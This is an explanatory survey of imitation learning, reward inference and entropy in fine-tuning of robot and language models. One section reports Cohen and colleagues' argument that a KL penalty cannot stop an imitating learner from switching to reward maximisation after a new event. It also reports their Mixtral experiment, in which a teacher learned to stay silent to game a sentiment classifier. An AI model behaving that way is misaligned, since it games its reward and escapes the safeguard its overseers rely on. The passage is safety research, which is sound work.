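Suppose the best action is 0.5 away from the mean of the clone's Gaussian policy. If the clone and the new policy both have a standard deviation of 0.1, moving the new policy's mean to that action gives a KL divergence of 12.5 nats. If both have a standard deviation of 0.01, the divergence is 1,250 nats, and the penalty's pull back towards the clone's mean is 100 times as strong.

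This would be reasonable if the clone's action distribution were narrow only where the clone had good evidence. But log loss fits the width only in the recorded states, and Rudner and colleagues found that elsewhere the width shrank as training went on. The distribution was therefore narrowest in states missing from the recordings, and the penalty forced the learner to copy the clone's poorly supported actions there. Neither adding an entropy bonus to the clone's training nor penalising large network weights prevented the shrinkage, and averaging several networks didn't fully prevent it.

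The proposed remedy is to clone the policy with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In a test where a simulated hand had to open a door, with 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success, the learner reached a 90 per cent success rate within 100,000 steps of practice. The best earlier method needed four times as many steps.

A second test on the door task shows that the widths were responsible. Rudner and colleagues gave every reference policy the same mean action, which succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on its own, and changed only how the width varied between states. With widths from neural networks, the trained learners never succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time, so training left them far worse than the policy they started from. With widths from the Gaussian process, they reached nearly 100 per cent. The network widths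 already had a lower limit, so setting one isn't enough, and the width has to grow in unfamiliar states.

The Gaussian process is slower to evaluate. With 15,000 recorded steps, a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. On the running robot HalfCheetah, however, a single demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as all 15,000.

### Fixed rewards for demonstrated steps

The simplest way to get a reward from demonstrations is to assign one by hand. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, give every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and everything the learner does a reward of 0. The method, short for soft Q imitation learning, has three steps:

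1. Store the demonstrations in the learner's memory, each step with a reward of 1.
2. Run the current policy, which chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q), and store its steps with a reward of 0.
3. Draw half a batch from the demonstrations and half from the learner's own steps, adjust Q to fit the soft Bellman equation on them, and return to step 2.

In unfamiliar states every action has a reward of 0, but Q is still higher for actions that lead back to the demonstrations. For example, if a walker should keep to a path and each step on it earns a reward of 1, then with a discount of 0.9 and ignoring entropy, the value of being on the path is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From the verge, stepping back onto the path has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while walking on for one more step first has a value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

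As the learner improves, its own good steps also enter the memory with a reward of 0. Because half of each batch comes from the demonstrations, the effective reward for perfect imitation falls only to about 0.5. All the values in the example then halve, but their order stays the same. Reddy and colleagues recommend stopping once the training error settles.

They also show that SQIL is close to behaviour cloning with an extra penalty. Let x = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), the reward that the current Q implies for a step. On a demonstrated step, the squared error is

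(x − 1)² = x² − 2x + 1

Minimising the −2x term raises the implied reward x. When x is summed over a run, most of the values cancel, leaving the log probability of the demonstrated actions, as in cloning, and a term for the starting state. The x² term penalises large implied rewards. On the learner's own steps the target is 0, so only x² is left, and this term brings the dynamics into the training.

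Reddy and colleagues compared SQIL with cloning and with the adversarial method GAIL on four games played from images and three simulated control tasks. SQIL outperformed cloning and was competitive with GAIL and, unlike GAIL, does not require training a classifier. But its rewards are never negative, so, like GAIL, it can be biased towards prolonging runs.

### IQ-Learn: one function for policy and reward

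Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, let the reward vary but never train it separately. They learn a single soft Q function, which determines both the policy, exp(Q − V), and the reward, Q − γE[V(s′)]. Writing x for that implied reward, one version of their method maximises

average of (x − c·x²) over the demonstrations − (1 − γ) · V(start)

Training repeats two steps:

1. Compute V from the current Q, and from V the implied reward of each demonstrated step.
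2. Adjust Q to raise the objective.

If c is zero, the values cancel along the demonstrations and leave the average of Q − V, which is the log likelihood, so IQ-Learn without its penalty is behaviour cloning. The penalty makes the training depend on the dynamics, but it also adds some bias. For a driver who goes north on 73 per cent of trips, the copy goes north on 63 per cent with c = 0.5 and on 71 per cent with c = 0.05. The learner does not have to practise, but the same cancellation holds for its own runs, so it can use them to estimate the last term. The training then includes the states the learner reaches.

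The penalty covers only demonstrated steps, and this affects the reward elsewhere. Against a learner with state-action distribution ρ_π, the best reward is

r = (1 − ρ_π/ρ_D) / (2c)

With c = 0.5, the reward is −1 for a step that the learner takes twice as often as the demonstrator does, and it has no lower limit for a step the demonstrator never takes. In states that neither has visited, the reward depends entirely on how the network generalises.

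Garg and colleagues reported that IQ-Learn scored three to seven times as high as earlier methods on Atari games. Later comparisons on robot tasks are less favourable. Ji and colleagues found that IQ-Learn succeeded 70 per cent of the time on average across five simulated manipulation tasks, against 91 per cent for Diffusion Policy, which is plain cloning. They were proposing a rival method and may not have tuned IQ-Learn as carefully as their own.

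### Coherent soft imitation learning

Watson and colleagues start from a finished clone and ask which reward would make it optimal. The inversion formula supplies one, the log of the clone's policy. They compare this with a prior policy p, usually uniform:

r(s, a) = α ln [π_clone(a | s) / p(a | s)]

The method, called coherent because the reward and the clone agree, has four steps:

1. Clone the demonstrator with a network whose predictions return to the prior in unfamiliar states.
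2. Compute the reward from the clone and keep it fixed.
3. Train Q on the demonstrations with this reward, so that it starts out consistent with the clone.
4. Practise in the environment with soft actor-critic or a similar method, with a KL penalty for leaving the clone.

Suppose the clone stays on the path 99 per cent of the time and strays 1 per cent of the time. With two actions and a temperature of 1, staying has a reward of 0.68 and straying has a reward of −3.91. On the verge, which the recordings don't cover, the clone matches the prior, so every action has a reward of 0. Returning to the path is worthwhile because copying the clone there gives an average reward of 0.64 per step. This average is the clone's KL divergence from the prior, so it can't be negative in any state.

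The first step needs a special network because the overconfidence that Rudner and colleagues found would otherwise give the learner more reward for leaving the path. Suppose the action is a steering position between −1 and 1. On the path, a bell curve of width 0.1 gives its central action a reward of 2.1. If the width shrinks to 0.01 off the path, the central action there has a reward of 4.4.

### Thirty minutes with a large robot model

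In June 2026, Scherer, Watson and colleagues applied the method to π0.5, a large pretrained robot model, in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*. Training its billions of parameters by reinforcement learning would take too much compute, so they fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations and froze it. They then cloned a much smaller policy from the same demonstrations. The robot executes the average of the two models' actions, and reinforcement learning updates only the small policy.

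Other methods train the small network to output a correction to the large model's action. Scherer and colleagues found that a clone of these corrections gave a poor reward, probably because it had learned the large model's errors rather than the demonstrator's behaviour.

They tested the method on six simulated tasks. The table shows their results converted to average success rates. The strongest rival method was ResFit, which learns corrections from a reward for success. For ResFit and the coherent method, the average covers all 500,000 steps of practice, including the early ones.

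| Task | π0.5 | π0.5 with ten times the demonstrations | Coherent method | ResFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | not tested | 94% | 87% |
| Coffee | 78% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Mug Cleanup | 68% | 76% | 79% | 85% |
| Threading | 14% | 2% | 79% | 2% |
| Nut Assembly | 22% | 54% | 28% | 1% |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

By the end of practice, the coherent method's success rate was at least 90 per cent on every task except Nut Assembly, and on Threading it had risen from 14 to 92 per cent. The method made little progress on Nut Assembly, a long task, where extra demonstrations helped much more. ResFit's figure for Threading is a median, and its runs varied widely, with some doing very well.

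The coherent method was the only one that never fell below π0.5 early in training. Such falls are common because an untrained Q function estimates the value of actions poorly, and training the policy on those estimates moves it away from the cloned behaviour. Scherer and colleagues also trained the same small network, with the same demonstrations, on a reward for success alone and without the penalty for departing from the clone. On Hammer Cleanup, where π0.5 succeeds 98 per cent of the time, this version averaged 29 per cent over training. Because it changed both the reward and the penalty, the comparison doesn't show which of them prevents the fall.

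On a real robot that had to push a cube along a track with a rounded tool, the coherent method reached a near-perfect success rate after about 28 minutes of practice. Giving π0.5 the same number of extra steps as demonstrations instead of practice raised its success rate only to about 50 per cent.

The method's only information about success is a signal that ends the run when the task is complete, so it reinforces whatever the demonstrators did, including their hesitations.

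### Reading a reward out of a diffusion policy

The slopes that a diffusion policy learns determine a soft-optimal demonstrator's soft Q only up to an unknown constant in each state. For example, adding 5 to the value of every action in one room of a house leaves the slopes unchanged, but a learner that used these values as rewards would have an incentive to stay in that room.

Ji and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the average value of 16 random actions in the same state from the value of each action. This correction is approximate. An exact one would subtract the soft value, which would leave the log-policy reward, a correct reward for the demonstrator's policy. Even so, on two simulated tasks, learners trained on the raw values stopped improving early, while those trained on the corrected values did almost as well as learners with a hand-designed reward. On one of the tasks, the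 learners trained on corrected values succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, the same as the policy that supplied the reward. Adding a reward for success worked best.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, estimate the missing value of each state. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a Q function whose slopes match the diffusion policy's and which ranks demonstrated actions above nearby ones, then compute V from it.
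2. Find an offset for each state that keeps the implied rewards, Q − γV(s′), small and gives final states a value of zero.
3. Train a reward network on the implied rewards.

The method does not need to train a policy to judge a reward. On six tasks it took between 0.4 and 1.9 hours, including the time to train the diffusion policy, and was usually two to three times as fast as the fastest alternative. Its rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards, compared with 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Removing the offsets made the results worse.

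These offsets can't be confirmed from the demonstrations alone, so the second stage favours offsets that keep rewards small, much as SQIL and IQ-Learn penalise large rewards. The correlations suggest that this was a good guess for the tasks tested, where it could be checked against the true rewards.

### Learning from failed attempts

None of these rewards can tell the learner that a faithful copy of the demonstrator keeps dropping the cup. Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, use real outcomes instead. Their method, Q-Planning, was published in August 2026. It freezes a large cloned robot model and trains a smaller Q function to predict success:

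1. Train Q on the demonstrations, with a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 before that.
2. When the robot has to act, draw 32 or 64 candidate action sequences from the clone and weight each by exp(Q/temperature). Carry out the start of the weighted average, then repeat.
3. After a round of attempts, add both successes and failures to the data, update Q and return to step 2.

Cloning can't use a failed attempt, because it would train the robot to repeat the failure, but a Q function can learn from the attempt that those actions have low value.

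| Task | Clone | With Q, before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 (simulated) | 90% | 93% | 99% |
| RoboTwin, 47 tasks (simulated) | 83% | 84% | 91% |
| Stacking cups (real) | 40% | 65% | 90% |
| Putting a card in a wallet (real) | 25% | 40% | 80% |

The real robots made five rounds of 20 attempts at each task. Fine-tuning the clone on its successful attempts alone raised the success rate to only 55 per cent for the cups and 30 per cent for the wallet, so the failed attempts also seem to have been useful for training.

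Some of the gain before practice may come from averaging. Q lies between 0 and 1 and the temperature is 1, so the best candidate gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the worst. If half the candidates have a Q of 0.6 and half 0.3, the better half gets only 57 per cent of the weight. The robot's action is therefore close to the plain average of the clone's samples, and testing that average would show how much Q adds. Averaging can't explain the later gains, because only Q changed. It also fails in some cases. If a clone had learned to drive round either side of a tree, averaging the two routes would steer the car into it. Picking the single best candidate avoids this problem, but it did worse on LIBERO-10, at 95 per cent.

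Q-Planning needs a person to label each real attempt as a success or failure. Like any reweighting of a clone, it can't find an action that the clone never proposes.

### Can a KL penalty keep a learner safe?

When a robot hand is learning to open a door, a clone that is uncertain in unfamiliar states is helpful because the KL penalty then leaves the learner free to explore. That freedom is dangerous if the penalty is meant to stop the learner from doing harm. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty can't be relied on to prevent harm when the reference policy only imitates a trusted one.

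One problem is that KL divergence depends on direction. Suppose people never take a certain harmful action, but their clone takes it 1 per cent of the time. The forward KL divergence from the people to the clone is only about 0.01. If a learner matches the clone exactly, the divergence from the learner to the clone is zero, but the divergence from the learner to the people is infinite, because the learner sometimes takes an action that they never take.

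The main argument has four premises:

1. The reward is imperfect, so a policy that nearly maximises it is likely to be harmful.
2. A careful imitator can't rule out odd behaviour in a new situation, because it hasn't seen what the demonstrator does there.
3. It should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour, because simple explanations deserve more weight.
4. Policies that nearly maximise a reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.

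Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about an ideal imitator that considers every possible program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. One such program is "act like the demonstrator until some new event happens, then maximise the reward". If it is 20 bits longer than "act like the demonstrator", it starts with about a millionth of that program's weight. This ratio stays the same until the event happens, because both programs predict the same actions up to then. After the event, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least about a millionth of the probability that the reward-maximiser gives it. A learner that starts maximising the reward at that point therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues.

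At 0.1 per nat, the switch incurs a one-time penalty of 1.4, which an extra reward of 0.05 per step offsets after 28 steps. More recordings of the demonstrator help very little. As recordings accumulate, the simplest new events stop being new, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. The learner wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The learner received more reward when a classifier judged the student's replies more positive. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the learner had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

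The trained teachers learned to stay silent. When the teacher says nothing, the student tends to say nothing too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a middling score of 0.5. Short exchanges also leave room for more of them. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it at the start to establish the pattern. Mixtral itself then assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher established the pattern only part of the time. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the untrained teacher above the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent of the time and above the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time.

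A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the reference policy would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent even that often, which would mean that the learner had moved further from people than from the model of people, but they didn't measure this. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the fourth premise, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that is impossible to build, and it shows that a harmful policy fits within the budget, not that training would find it.

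Cohen and colleagues would keep KL penalties, which still rule out anything the reference policy never does, but change the imitator. Their "pessimistic" imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If the true model is in the set, no action gets more probability than the demonstrator would give it, so staying close to the imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the demonstrator. Where the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the learner asks a person for help.

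Such a learner would sometimes stop and wait, and staying close to human behaviour could keep it from far exceeding human ability. Nobody yet has a practical way to build the imitator. Training several networks and taking the lowest probability that any of them gives might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. Rudner and colleagues also found that their groups of networks could still be overconfident in states far from the demonstrations, where the learner would most need to ask for help.

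## Should a language model trained on demonstrations have more entropy or less?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on example answers with log loss, so it is behaviour cloning with words as actions. Log loss kept the driver's 73/27 split at the fork because the recordings contained both kinds of trip. Fine-tuning data usually contain only one answer to each question, even if thousands of others would be as good. A model that fits such data perfectly gives the recorded answer every time.

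Researchers disagree about how varied a language model's answers to new questions should be after it is trained on demonstrations. Some add entropy during fine-tuning and others remove it, and both groups report better results, mainly because they measure success differently. Extra entropy helps when the model can make many attempts, and less entropy helps when it has only one.

### Text as a deterministic task

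A language model's actions add tokens to the text, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. The entropy of a whole answer therefore equals its causal entropy, and the luck term that separated feature matching from maximum likelihood in earlier sections is zero. We can also treat a whole answer as one action chosen from an enormous number of possible answers.

### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

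In October 2025, Li, Vu and colleagues, in *Beyond Imitation: Recovering Dense Rewards from Demonstrations*, proved that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of IQ-Learn, the method that uses one soft Q function for both policy and reward. We have already seen that IQ-Learn without its penalty is behaviour cloning, because the soft values cancel along a demonstration. With text and no discount, they cancel exactly for every single answer, because there is no luck to average out:

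Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀) = Σₜ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

The left side is IQ-Learn's objective, and the right side is the log probability that fine-tuning maximises. The model's logits, the scores it converts into token probabilities, serve as Q.

Li, Vu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning learns a reward as well as a policy. But every policy is soft-optimal for the reward given by its own log-probabilities, so their equivalence proof alone doesn't show that this reward captures what makes an answer good. They also prove that the error in an inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. This bound requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, but the equivalence proof uses no penalty, so the bound doesn't directly apply to a reward taken from a fine-tuned model.

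The more practical question is whether training on the reward helps. The log probability of a token is never positive, so a learner that maximised the total would favour short answers. Li, Vu and colleagues therefore subtract the log probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r(s, a) = ln π_final(a | s) − ln π_halfway(a | s)

This gives a separate reward for each token. In one example, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime. When the researchers changed 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution, the reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little at most other tokens.

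They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 examples, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on the same questions. GPT-4o compared each model's answers from before and after the reinforcement learning. The table shows the later answers' win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

| Model | Reward for each token | Whole reward at the end | No halfway model subtracted |
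|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 49.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 48.1% |

The method did better than fine-tuning when it subtracted the halfway model and worse when it didn't. Giving the reward token by token clearly helped Mistral but added little for the other models.

Li, Vu and colleagues' training may also have improved answers partly by reducing the model's entropy. Training on the log-policy reward at temperature 1 would return the fine-tuned model, but they used almost no regularisation, with a KL weight of 0.00001. Their model still beat the fine-tuned one on another benchmark across the sampling temperatures they tried, which suggests that lower entropy wasn't the whole explanation.

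### Other ways to get a reward from example answers

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) adapts coherent soft imitation learning to language models. The reward is the log of the whole answer's probability under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the pretrained model. Training on this reward pushes the model further in the direction that fine-tuning moved it. For example, suppose fine-tuning raised one answer's probability from 10 to 20 per cent and lowered all the others in proportion. With a KL penalty of weight 0.5 for diverging from the fine-tuned model, the best policy gives that answer a probability of 56 per cent.

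The method can use new questions that have no example answers. On Mistral-7B, it raised the average score across four benchmarks from 30.0 to 32.4, mostly through better instruction following and conversation. Maths and science scores barely changed. Fine-tuning for longer instead lowered the average to 24.2. Zhang and colleagues also tried a reward for each token but had trouble with answer length. They compared the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one rather than with a halfway copy, which may explain why Li, Vu and colleagues had more success.

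*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) rewards a model for answers that are similar in meaning to the example answer. The model generates eight answers to each question, and a separate network converts each answer and the example into vectors. The reward is higher the more closely the two vectors point in the same direction, so a good paraphrase can score well even if it shares few words with the example.

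On one dataset, this raised Qwen-7B's win rate on the AlpacaEval chat benchmark to 26.3 per cent, against 21.0 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning first and then using the similarity reward gave 30.7 per cent. Results on other tasks were mixed. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether a program works. With a different dataset and the smaller of two similarity networks, the same model solved 56.7 per cent of a set of programming problems, no more than before training, while fine-tuning reached 65.2 per cent.

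### The case for adding entropy

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that log loss discards useful knowledge. If the recorded sentence is "I like coffee", log loss raises the probability of "coffee" and lowers that of every other token, including "tea". Their alternative, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation), repeats two steps:

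1. Make a sharpened copy of the model's current predictions, q ∝ π^(1/β), with β below 1.
2. Raise the recorded token's logit and lower the others' in proportion to q.

With β = 1, the copy is the model itself and the method is ordinary log loss. Li, Chen and colleagues use β = 0.7. The table applies both methods to a four-token example of theirs, with changes calculated for a step size of 1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (recorded) | Token 4 |
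|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Change in logit, log loss | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| Change in logit, GEM | −0.46 | −0.31 | +0.83 | −0.06 |

GEM lowers the logit of the most likely wrong token more than log loss does, and that of the least likely token less. Its updates also shrink sooner as the recorded token becomes more likely. Suppose the recorded token has reached a probability of 90 per cent and ten alternatives have 1 per cent each. Log loss raises the recorded token's logit by 0.10, while GEM raises it by 0.016.

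If p is the distribution of the demonstrator's answers, GEM's solution is proportional to p^β. This is the policy that minimises reverse KL with an extra entropy bonus of weight 1/β − 1, which is about 0.43 for β = 0.7. At the fork, it would turn the driver's 73/27 split into 67/33. The formula assumes that every answer has a positive probability under p. With only one recorded answer per question, GEM also keeps raising that answer's probability towards 1, so in practice it preserves variety by raising it more gently during a limited amount of training.

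Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with GEM and with log loss. The average entropy of the model was 0.76 after GEM and 0.42 after log loss. When each model wrote one program per problem, the success rates were almost equal, at 32.6 per cent for GEM and 32.7 per cent for log loss. With 100 attempts per problem, the GEM model solved 82.5 per cent and the log-loss model 75.5 per cent. GEM also reduced forgetting, as fine-tuning lowered the average score on six general benchmarks by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 points with log loss.

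*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly attributes the loss of variety to small datasets, which lead a model to concentrate on the few answers it sees.

### The case for removing entropy

In September 2026, Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, in *Entropy Regularization*, proposed the opposite change. They consider tasks such as maths and programming, where a verifier can check an answer and any correct one will do. Their training loss is

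log loss + λ · entropy

so a higher λ makes the model more certain. Their argument starts from the fact that log loss depends only on the probability of the recorded answer. Two models can give that answer the same probability and differ in how much of the rest they put on wrong answers.

They give an example of how this can mislead training. Every question has three possible answers, of which 1 and 2 are always correct and 3 is always wrong. The demonstrator chooses between 1 and 2 by tossing a fair coin. The learner can choose the demonstrator's own policy or one from a large family of "guessing" policies. For each question, a guessing policy favours either answer 1 or answer 2, giving it probability 5/8. It gives the other correct answer 1/8 and the wrong answer 1/4.

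If each question appears only once in the recordings, there is a guessing policy whose most likely answer to every question is the recorded one. The table compares that policy with the demonstrator's.

| Policy | Probability of recorded answer | Log loss | Entropy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0% |
| Best-fitting guesser | 5/8 | 0.470 | 0.900 | 25% |

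Training with log loss selects the policy that guesses, which gets a quarter of new questions wrong. Recording more demonstrations doesn't help if there are so many possible questions that they rarely repeat. With the entropy term, training selects the demonstrator's policy instead once the term's weight λ exceeds about 1.08.

However, low entropy is only a rough sign of correctness. Suppose the guessers instead gave their favourite 85 per cent, the other correct answer 5 per cent and the wrong answer 10 per cent. The best-fitting guesser would then have a lower log loss (0.163) and a lower entropy (0.518) than the demonstrator's policy, so it could not be rejected at any value of λ. Penalising the number of answers with nonzero probability would still work, because the guesser has three and the demonstrator has two. Dhanakshirur and colleagues prove their theorem for a smooth measure that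 gradually approaches this count, with a penalty that grows with the number of recordings. Their main experiments use ordinary entropy and a fixed λ.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models that could already follow instructions on 300 to 1,000 examples per task. The table shows accuracy when the model always chose its most likely next token. The first and last rows are for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. MBPP contains short programming tasks, and MATH contains competition maths problems.

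| Task | Log loss alone | Best λ | Strongest λ tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with worked solutions | 49.1% | 58.2% (λ = 8) | 58.2% (λ = 8) |
| MBPP | 52.7% | 57.1% (λ = 1) | 53.8% (λ = 6) |
| MATH | 42.0% | 47.2% (λ = 4) | 46.7% (λ = 8) |
| GSM8K with answers only | 11.2% | 12.9% (λ = 2) | 5.6% (λ = 8) |

Every penalty they tried beat log loss on the first three tasks, although too strong a penalty lost most of the gain on MBPP. The last row is a control in which the target was just the final number, so there was only one correct output. The gain largely vanished. This fits their explanation, but the control also replaced a long derivation with a few tokens and made the task much harder, so it changed more than the number of correct outputs.

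The gains were about twice as large when the model sampled its answers, with its GSM8K score rising from 38.3 to 57.3 per cent. Much of this extra gain is possible without changing the training. The model trained with log loss alone scored 49.1 per cent on GSM8K when it always took its most likely token. On MBPP, the same method raised that model's score from 42.2 to 52.7 per cent, slightly above the best sampled result with the penalty. The scores in the table are better evidence that the penalty changes what the model learns, because sharpening the probabilities wouldn't change which token is most likely.

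Dhanakshirur and colleagues don't report how the models scored before fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether the penalty works partly by limiting damage from training on a small dataset. The theory also doesn't fit the experiments closely. When they moved the penalty towards counting possible answers, as in the theorem, the results got worse, and in one case accuracy fell to 18.8 per cent, from 47.2 per cent with log loss alone.

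### When any correct answer will do

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier and more general account of why imitation can be the wrong goal. A maths problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation. A learner that needs only one of them has no reason to learn how often a particular person would write each.

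Log loss works well when the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small known class, as in the results on long tasks. Joshi and colleagues think it is more reasonable to assume that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a small class, without restricting how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. Choosing between these assumptions resembles choosing between behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning with a restricted reward.

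Log loss can fail badly even with unlimited data. Suppose the true rule accepts 101 answers to a question, a false rule accepts 100, and the demonstrator always gives the one answer that both accept. The learner has one candidate policy for each rule, which chooses evenly among the answers that rule accepts. The false rule's policy gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/100, and the true rule's policy gives it 1/101. Minimising log loss therefore selects the false rule's policy, which is right 1 per cent of the time. An entropy penalty would favour the same policy, because it also has slightly lower entropy.

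Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that votes among the candidate rules. Every rule starts with a weight of 1, and for each question the learner does the following:

1. Give the answer with the greatest total weight of rules that accept it.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and delete every rule that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

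The learner never finds out whether its answer was correct. Even so, if the demonstrator is always right, the learner makes at most as many mistakes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. With a million rules, that is 19 mistakes. The learner chose the answer with the most weight, so the weight added in step 3 can't exceed the weight deleted in step 2, and the total never rises above a million. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, and a 20th doubling would take that weight above a million. Without the doubling, there could be hundreds of thousands of mistakes.

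This learner gives one answer to each question, so its policy has zero entropy, but it chooses that answer by working out which answers are correct. Dhanakshirur and colleagues note that the method generally requires too much computation to be practical, so they use an entropy penalty instead.

### One attempt or many

Entropy combines kinds of variety that matter differently. If c is the probability that the model answers correctly, then

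entropy = uncertainty about being correct + c · (spread among correct answers) + (1 − c) · (spread among wrong answers)

In the three-answer example, the demonstrator's entropy is 0.693 nats, all from variety among correct answers. The guesser's entropy is 0.900 nats, of which 0.338 come from variety among correct answers and 0.562 from uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. GEM is meant to preserve useful alternatives and the entropy penalty is meant to remove errors, but neither method can distinguish useful alternatives from wrong ones without a verifier.

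Whether too much or too little entropy is worse depends partly on the number of attempts. Suppose one model always gives the same answer to a problem and is right on 60 per cent of problems. Another varies its answers and has a 40 per cent chance of being right on each attempt at any problem. The consistent model is better with one attempt. With a verifier, the varied model solves 64 per cent of problems in two attempts and 99 per cent in ten. The consistent model stays at 60 per cent because it repeats the same answers.

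The two sets of experiments fit this pattern. GEM's advantage in programming appeared when the model had many attempts. Dhanakshirur and colleagues measured only single attempts, so their results don't show whether lower entropy still helps when a system generates many answers and selects one. They didn't compare their method with GEM, and the two papers use different models and very different amounts of data, so the sizes of their gains can't be compared.

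If the aim is to reproduce how a population answers, both changes distort the proportions. GEM would turn the driver's 73/27 split into 67/33, and an entropy penalty with λ = 1 would turn it into 91/9. Plain log loss gives the right split if there are enough recordings per question.

### Why reinforcement learning lowers entropy

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning has a reward that can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual objective as also including a KL penalty, often with the fine-tuned model as the reference policy.

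Suppose the fine-tuned model gives one correct answer 30 per cent of the time, another correct answer 10 per cent and a wrong answer 60 per cent. Correct answers have a reward of 1 and the wrong one has 0. With a KL weight of 0.1, the best policy gives the first correct answer about 75 per cent of the time and the second about 25 per cent, and almost never gives the wrong one. Entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.56 nats, but the ratio between the correct answers is still three to one. The fall is harmless because it comes from removing mistakes.

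Without the penalty, every split between the correct answers has the same expected reward, but training still tends to favour the more common one. In a simple policy-gradient method, each answer's logit rises in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The average reward is 0.4 at the start, so the initial rise is proportional to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the common correct answer and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the rarer one.

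*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing successful answers concentrates the model's probabilities, so it explores less, finds fewer new successes and reinforces an even narrower set. If nothing interrupts the loop, the model ends up confident and stops learning, a failure called entropy collapse. *R^3* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues (2025) found that entropy collapses early in training and that performance then levels off too soon.

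Jiang and colleagues report that Cui's group traced the fall in entropy to the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage, or how much better it does than average. If the better of two tokens has a probability of 90 per cent and training raises that to 95, entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If the better token starts at 10 per cent and training raises it to 20, entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.50. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens the model already favours are mostly the right ones, which is often the case after good fine-tuning.

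### Can training preserve useful variety?

Several remedies for entropy collapse target the tokens that cause it. Cui's group limits updates on tokens with unusually high covariance. *UloRL* (2025) stops training on tokens in correct answers once the model predicts them with high probability. In three models, entropy gradually fell during ordinary training but rose when the researchers left these tokens out. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also traces the collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, and adjusts how much they count in training.

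A plain entropy bonus can also help. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a bonus weight of 0.005 prevented early collapse more effectively than 0.001 and gave better test results. Raising the sampling temperature seems less useful, since *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that it delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. The same paper cites an argument that a KL penalty preserves entropy by keeping the model near a stable reference, as in the example with two correct answers.

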